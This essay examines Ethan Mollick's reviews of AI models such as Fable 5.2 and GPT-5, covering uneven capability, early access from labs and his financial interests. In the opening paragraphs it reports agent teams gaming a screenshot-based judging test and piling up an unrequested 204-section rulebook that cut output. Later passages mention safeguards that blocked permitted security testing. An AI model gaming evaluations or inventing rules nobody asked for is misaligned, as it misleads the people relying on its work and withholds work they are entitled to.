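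The worlds varied in quality, and the teams repeated one another. Three teams separately made a whirlwind of animals, one of reindeer, one of manta rays and one of storks. Mollick told the agents to stop making new worlds and polish the ones they had.

The agents turned this into an exam. A new version of a world had to beat the old one in 12 test screenshots, on which a panel of AI judges voted without knowing which version was which. The teams soon learned to fix whatever appeared in those 12 pictures. The lead agent banned this and made the judging stricter. By the next morning there was a rulebook with 84 sections, which Mollick had not asked for. Each new problem led to a new rule, and the agents never removed an old one. After 12 days the rulebook had 204 sections and 87,500 words, about as long as a novel, and it took up much of the text an agent can work with at one time.

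To release a new world, a team now had to get its idea approved, satisfy three AI judges and have the code checked against the whole rulebook, which took nearly a day. Output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to about a dozen. Part of that drop must be because Mollick had told the agents to stop making new worlds. He sent some agents to investigate, then had Fable set up another team to act as outside consultants. Their report was too long and dense for him to read closely, but output recovered to more than 30 a day and most of the quality checks stayed in place.

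Mollick recognised all this from human organisations, and said that many people would fail the test too if creating a bureaucracy ruled out general intelligence. The comparison is fair, but somebody in a human firm would probably have complained about the rulebook within 12 days. None of the agents did, although many had the job of finding faults. They patched the individual faults they found, but Mollick, as the user, had to ask whether the work had become too long, too repetitive or no fun.

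These failures are harder to assess than the surgeon riddle. Anyone can see that o3's answer was wrong, and a benchmark could include the question. But a 182-page paper might be correct on every page and still be a failure. The cause of these failures is also less certain. Mollick accepted that the rulebook began with his own vague order to polish, and with the Auden website he couldn't always tell whether a problem came from a difference in taste, his instructions or the model. Readers who want to know what Fable 5.2 does badly therefore have to rely on his judgement more than they did in 2025.

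### Evidence from other tests

Mollick wrote that the jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". But according to the newsletter post *Fable Falls On Its Face*, an earlier Fable model still couldn't count fingers and missed the point of a silly maths meme that Google's Gemini understood. One post about an earlier model can't establish whether Fable 5.2 makes such mistakes, or how often. Neither can Mollick's review, because none of his examples was a short, easy question of that kind.

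Epoch AI's tests of everyday work bear more directly on the claim about human experts. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported an earlier round from October in *We tried to automate Epoch*, with tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. They created the tests partly because ordinary benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. The leading models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The six models that Hong tested in November, including Fable 5.2, all fell short of the standard for employees, even the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

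One small research organisation can't represent most intellectual work, and its staff may be better than most experts. But if Fable 5.2 were as good as most experts at most computer work, it should have had a fair chance of meeting that standard. Its result is a good reason to take Mollick's "almost" seriously.

Mollick tested Fable 5.2 on jobs for which it is worth the money, such as rebuilding a lost course and running 28 teams of agents. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote that for most purposes it is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper model. He saves Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, and thinks Opus 5.5 is better at editing. Anthropic itself recommends Opus 5.5 for most work. Someone who mainly wants help with letters and summaries could therefore read Mollick's review, pay for Fable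 5.2 and notice little difference.

The choice of tasks can also change which model ranks first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they thought it was bad at software engineering, and called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. A test with only software tasks might have ranked another model first.

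Part of what Mollick meant by Jagged AGI in 2025 was going beyond the best human experts, but his 2026 definition gives a model no extra credit for this. Three weeks after the review, he reported that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Betting markets had forecast a proof in 2035. This is much stronger evidence of superhuman ability than the two-minute cheese shop example. His 2025 definition also required real changes to how people work, and he was more cautious about this. He called AI a "single-player technology" and argued that a firm gains no advantage as an organisation just by giving every employee a powerful AI.

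## Early access and how close a reviewer should be to the labs

Mollick's fullest statement about his dealings with AI companies is a note at the end of his August 2025 review of GPT-5 in One Useful Thing. He wrote that he takes no money from any AI lab and has no agreements with them "besides NDAs" (nondisclosure agreements, or contracts to keep information confidential). He added that he doesn't show the labs any posts "before I write them", presumably meaning before he publishes them. He ended his April 2026 review of GPT-5.5 with a shorter version, saying that he takes no money from OpenAI or any other lab and that OpenAI had not seen the post in advance.

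His review of Claude Fable 5 came out less than seven weeks later. He mentions early access in the first sentence but says nothing about money or who saw the text. The April statement covered every lab, so presumably Anthropic wasn't paying him either, but someone who read only the Fable 5 review would not have known that. On 10 November 2026, the day after the Fable 5.2 review, Topol told his readers that Mollick evaluates all the new models independently and that no AI company funds him. Topol thought this put Mollick in a very small group of experts. He gave no source, and may have been relying on Mollick's own statements.

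One of Mollick's mistakes is some evidence that the labs don't see his drafts. According to a note that Willison reproduced, Anthropic contacted Mollick about the error in his Claude 3.7 post only after he had published it. If Anthropic had read a draft, it would presumably have corrected him sooner.

Simon Willison, who also reviews new models, discloses much more than Mollick does. In *About me*, he lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini and Mistral among those that invite him to preview products, often under an NDA or an embargo (a ban on publishing before a set time). The invitations often come with free model credits and places at events. He also adds disclosures to individual posts. When Microsoft showed him a coding tool in Seattle, he told readers that the company had paid for his flight, hotel and some dinners. Mollick doesn't say in his notes whether the labs give him free use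 of their models or pay for any travel. Free use could be worth a lot to him because he runs projects that last nine and a half hours.

The US Federal Trade Commission (2025) includes early access to a product among the benefits that endorsers may have to disclose. They must disclose a benefit if it might affect how much weight readers give the endorsement and a significant minority of readers would not expect it. The guidance covers endorsements in advertising, so it may not apply to a review that the company neither ordered nor saw. Mollick would have little trouble complying anyway, since he usually mentions his access at the start.

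### Books, talks and advice

Mollick's statement covers money from AI labs, but he earns money from AI in other ways. He began the Fable 5.2 review by thanking readers for making *Co-Existence* a New York Times bestseller two weeks in a row, and included a link to buy it. He also gives paid talks. In its *Ethan Mollick Speaker Profile*, the booking agency Gotham Artists put his fee at $20,000 to $30,000 in 2024. In its *Speaker notes*, PepTalk cites another website's figure of $20,000 to $50,000 for a keynote in 2026, and warns clients to treat it as an indication. In an older biography, the agency Speakers Inc described him as an adviser to several start-ups and organisations.

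This income gives him no reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic. It does depend on AI being important, since few people would pay $20,000 for a talk about a technology that had stalled. That might make him a little too generous to every new model. But many of his readers and clients use these models at work and would soon notice if he praised a bad one.

It is harder to say how much his contacts matter. In July 2025, on WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?*, host Meghna Chakrabarti introduced him as someone who had advised the White House and Fortune 500 companies. The Washington Speakers Bureau, which offers him as a speaker, displays an April 2024 Wall Street Journal headline that names Google among the organisations he was advising. Google makes the Gemini models he reviews. The headline doesn't show what the advice was or whether Google paid for it, and by August 2025 he was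 saying he took no money from any lab.

In a 2026 interview with Sana Labs, which makes AI software for workplaces, Mollick said he spends his time talking to the AI labs and to chief executives, and that "nobody knows anything". These conversations probably help him understand the models, but they may also make it awkward to harshly criticize the work of people he will soon talk to again, even if nobody pays him.

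### The launch of GPT-5

A couple of weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, it invited the developers Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak, Shawn Wang and Willison to its headquarters for a preview. OpenAI paid them to try the new models for a couple of hours while a professional crew filmed them, and the video was on YouTube by launch day. Willison had to sign an NDA and a waiver allowing the use of video. He lists this as the only time he has accepted payment from a company that sells language models, and says OpenAI asked for no control over what he wrote, apart from the embargo. After using GPT-5 every day for two weeks, he called it his new favourite model, though not a dramatic departure from earlier ones.

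Mollick also had early access, though he was not one of the five. His review, *GPT-5: It Just Does Stuff*, opened by saying that the model was a big deal. He then pasted that opening into ChatGPT and told GPT-5 to do "something very dramatic" to illustrate his point. It wrote a paragraph in which each sentence was one word longer than the last and the first letters spelled "This is a Big Deal". The paragraph was clever, and Mollick printed his instruction, but he had in effect asked the model to write its own advertisement. For a more practical test, he asked for ten start-up ideas and told the model to pick the best and start working on it. It produced draft web pages, LinkedIn posts and simple financial figures, work he thought would have taken a team of MBA students a couple of hours.

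Tyler Cowen, who also had early access, was just as enthusiastic. In Marginal Revolution's *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review* (2025), he called the model the best learning tool he had and linked to Mollick's review.

Other users were less impressed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) contrasted the mixed reception with the qualified praise from people who had tried the model early. Fortune (2025) reported that customers missed older models, which some had treated as therapists or romantic partners, and that developers complained of worse performance. Many blamed the router, the automatic switch that decides which version of GPT-5 answers a request. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, OpenAI had made GPT-5 the only choice in ChatGPT without notice, and the router failed immediately.

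Browne had loved GPT-5 in testing, and people now called him a shill. *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, a post on the technology blog Birchtree, described his response as "basically an apology video that isn't really an apology". Browne said the public was using a different GPT-5 from the one he had tested. The broken router makes this more believable, but people outside OpenAI can't compare the two versions.

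Two days after the launch, Mollick complained about the router as well. He wrote, as quoted by Willison (2025), that people who asked "GPT-5" for something sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes "one of the worst", and that the model could change within a conversation. He pointed to rankings by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. GPT-5 ranked first when set to think hard, but below GPT-4.1, an older model, when set to think as little as possible.

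Unlike Browne, Mollick was not taking anything back, since his review had already reported that the router usually sent his request for an otter drawing to a weak model. But he had also predicted that automatic selection would help most people and would mainly be a problem for more serious users. By 9 August he was calling the routing problem "the issue with GPT-5 in a nutshell".

His start-up test had also used GPT-5 Thinking, a stronger version that paying subscribers could choose, and he wrote that he trusted the weaker versions much less. So his praise was largely for a model that many ChatGPT users would not get unless the router picked it. The next day, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring back the older GPT-4o and to show users which model was answering them.

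### For and against early access

The best argument for early access is that it gives a reviewer time. Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that Fable 5 would work for up to a dozen hours on one of his longer specifications. A reviewer who started on release day could barely finish one such project before the first buyers wanted advice, and would have no time to correct it. Birchtree advised against very confident claims about any new model in the first few days, because people tend to celebrate each one and find its faults later. A reviewer who has already used the model for two weeks, as Willison had with GPT-5, is in a better position to publish on release day.

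But Birchtree's author also thought that taking part in the launch had affected Browne's opinion, whatever Browne believed. He said the same thing happens to people who attend Apple's and Google's conferences, and admitted that he had been more excited than usual when he recorded a podcast in a special room at a conference. He was criticizing Browne and influencers in general, and did not mention Mollick. A professor trying a model at his own desk is probably less likely to get carried away than someone on a film set. Even so, Mollick's reviews can help promote a launch. For Fable 5.2, he asked the model for the most impressive thing he could share with people "when you launch".

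An embargo also means that hardly anyone can check the reviewer's claims for a while. Hacker News readers couldn't check Mollick's Fable 5 map until he published it, and they reported apparent errors within hours.

A more serious problem is that a reviewer may fear the consequences of a bad review. Under the Federal Trade Commission's guidance, if a company gives people a free product and $30 to review it, and they believe they might suffer for a bad review, telling readers about the gift is not enough. Labs don't pay Mollick for his reviews, but a lab could stop sending him models. If he worried about that, disclosing his early access would not remove the worry.

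His record suggests that the labs tolerate some criticism. OpenAI gave him early access to GPT-5.5 eight months after he complained about GPT-5, and Anthropic gave him Fable 5.2 after he complained about Fable 5's price and oversensitive safeguards. However, he has been favourable overall about every model in his main reviews since February 2025. That may be only because the models were so much better than earlier ones, but his record doesn't show how a lab would respond if he told readers not to bother with its new model.

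A lab can also influence launch-day coverage without pressuring anyone, by giving early access to people who already like AI. Even if they are all honest, their coverage will be more favourable than the average user's opinion. Reviewers also can't count on getting access each time. Anthropic let Willison preview its web version of Claude Code in 2025 but gave him no early access to Fable 5. He didn't say why, and there may have been no particular reason.

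Companies sometimes offer much more than a model to try. In August 2026 OpenAI took a group of social media creators to "OpenAI Summer Camp" at a luxury hotel in New York's Hudson Valley, with private cabins, beekeeping and farm-to-table dinners. Andrew Yeung, who comments on the creator economy, put the cost at $10,000 a head (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead*). He thought OpenAI should have spent the money on teaching the wider public about AI. OpenAI said it wanted to give creators hands-on experience with its new ChatGPT Work tools, and that working with creators in this way was standard in the industry.

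OpenAI's defence would be more convincing for Mollick's kind of access. He has to use a model to review it, whereas guests could have tried ChatGPT Work without a private cabin or a beehive. One guest posted photographs with a caption that tagged OpenAI and mentioned letting an AI assistant do the work to leave more time for enjoyment. Readers can't learn much about the tools from that post, while Mollick's reviews at least include prompts and results they can examine.

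### Verdicts without early access

If early access made reviewers much too generous, people without it should have been noticeably less impressed. The Fable models offer a few comparisons.

Willison published *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (2026) on release day, after using the model for about five and a half hours. He called the model "something of a beast", slow and expensive, and said the challenge was to find tasks it couldn't do. He had planned to spend the day adding a feature to his own software so that an agent could pause mid-task to ask the user for approval. Fable added the feature and made four related improvements to another of his programs. Willison thought this was several days' worth of work and was very impressed by the design, tests and documentation.

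So Mollick was not unusual in finding Fable 5 remarkable. Willison's review is stronger in one respect, because he is a programmer and was judging changes to software he had written himself. Although he had no early access, he also gave buyers a more precise and useful figure for the cost. Mollick wrote that Fable was twice as expensive as Claude Opus and guessed that using it for real work would cost "a lot". Willison reported using $110.42 worth of the model in one day, on a subscription that cost him $100 a month.

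This is only one comparison, and Willison is not a complete outsider. He had also liked GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, both of which he tried before release, and he may hope for more previews. Willison's review makes it unlikely that Mollick's enthusiasm for Fable 5 came only from his early access. But it can't rule out that access had a smaller effect, or show that Mollick would be equally reliable about a disappointing model.

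Writing before the launch can also make a reviewer miss what others will argue about. Some AI researchers objected to Anthropic's limits on using Fable 5 for their work, and one said that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. Fortune (2026) noted that Mollick "did not focus on the restrictions". He did complain about the safeguards on security topics, which had interrupted his tests.

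Turner (2026) also ran a small test of the Fable 5.2 review in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*. He took Mollick's request for the most impressive thing the model could make, adapted it to his own newsletter, and ran it the day after the launch. From one prompt, Fable took about 15 minutes to build a web page that turns a sentence into DNA code, breaks the code into short, error-filled pieces as a sequencing machine would, and tries to reassemble it in two ways. This used about 5% of the weekly allowance on a $20-a-month plan. Turner was impressed but warned that anyone doing real biology would probably run into the model's safeguards.

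His result supports Mollick's claim that Fable 5.2 can make something clever from a single vague request, and suggests that readers can check some of Mollick's demonstrations cheaply. Downes believed he couldn't afford to check them, and relied on Mollick's honesty. But nobody is likely to repeat the project that used 28 teams of agents on a $20 plan, so most readers, like Downes, have to rely on Mollick's honesty for the largest demonstrations.

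A week after the launch, Mowshowitz advised that most work doesn't need Fable 5.2. Readers may get such practical advice by waiting a few days.

### Opportunity, harm and risk

Dave Karpf, a political scientist, criticised Mollick's work in 2023, when Mollick's experiment with Boston Consulting Group was new, but said nothing about early access. He joked that the experiment had given consultants, a profession of "bullshit generators", a tool for generating more of it. He called Mollick's research serious and methodologically sound, but thought that Mollick never examined the social assumptions behind it. Karpf thought the opportunities Mollick saw for individuals to get rich would cause problems for society if nobody kept an eye on the entrepreneurs.

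Karpf worried mainly about incentives. Start-ups raise money by promising too much, employers want to cut costs, and technology companies seek long contracts with governments and older industries. He expected this to leave people relying on AI for critical work it couldn't do well, as he thought had happened with "big data". AI has improved a lot since then, which weakens the part of his argument about exaggerated abilities. But a better model can still make money for its owner at other people's expense, and Mollick's launch reviews are mostly about what one person can do with a model.

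Some of Mollick's readers have made similar points. A commenter on his GPT-5.5 review asked what it meant for Wharton's students if a machine could produce a doctoral student's paper in an afternoon, and thought the issue deserved more than a passing mention. A commenter on his Fable 5 review feared that software would again belong to whoever had the most capital, because making it now means paying for large amounts of computing.

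Mollick does discuss these questions elsewhere. In an Axios interview, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), he called for policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them. He said AI was damaging schools but could also become a universal tutor, and he wanted journalists to pay more attention to the views of workers and managers. He also said that most of the chief executives he talks to don't want pure automation. That may not be true of companies generally, since executives may be reluctant to tell a well-known professor that they plan to fire their staff.

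When asked about researchers who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, Mollick replied that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but that the subject was taking attention away from a thousand other things that were already going to happen. He had made a similar argument on WBUR in July 2025. He may be right that public attention is limited, though he gave Axios no evidence that people who worry about extinction care less about jobs or schools. His reviews contain little about catastrophic risk. He tested Fable 5 on everything except software security, which its safeguards essentially ruled out.
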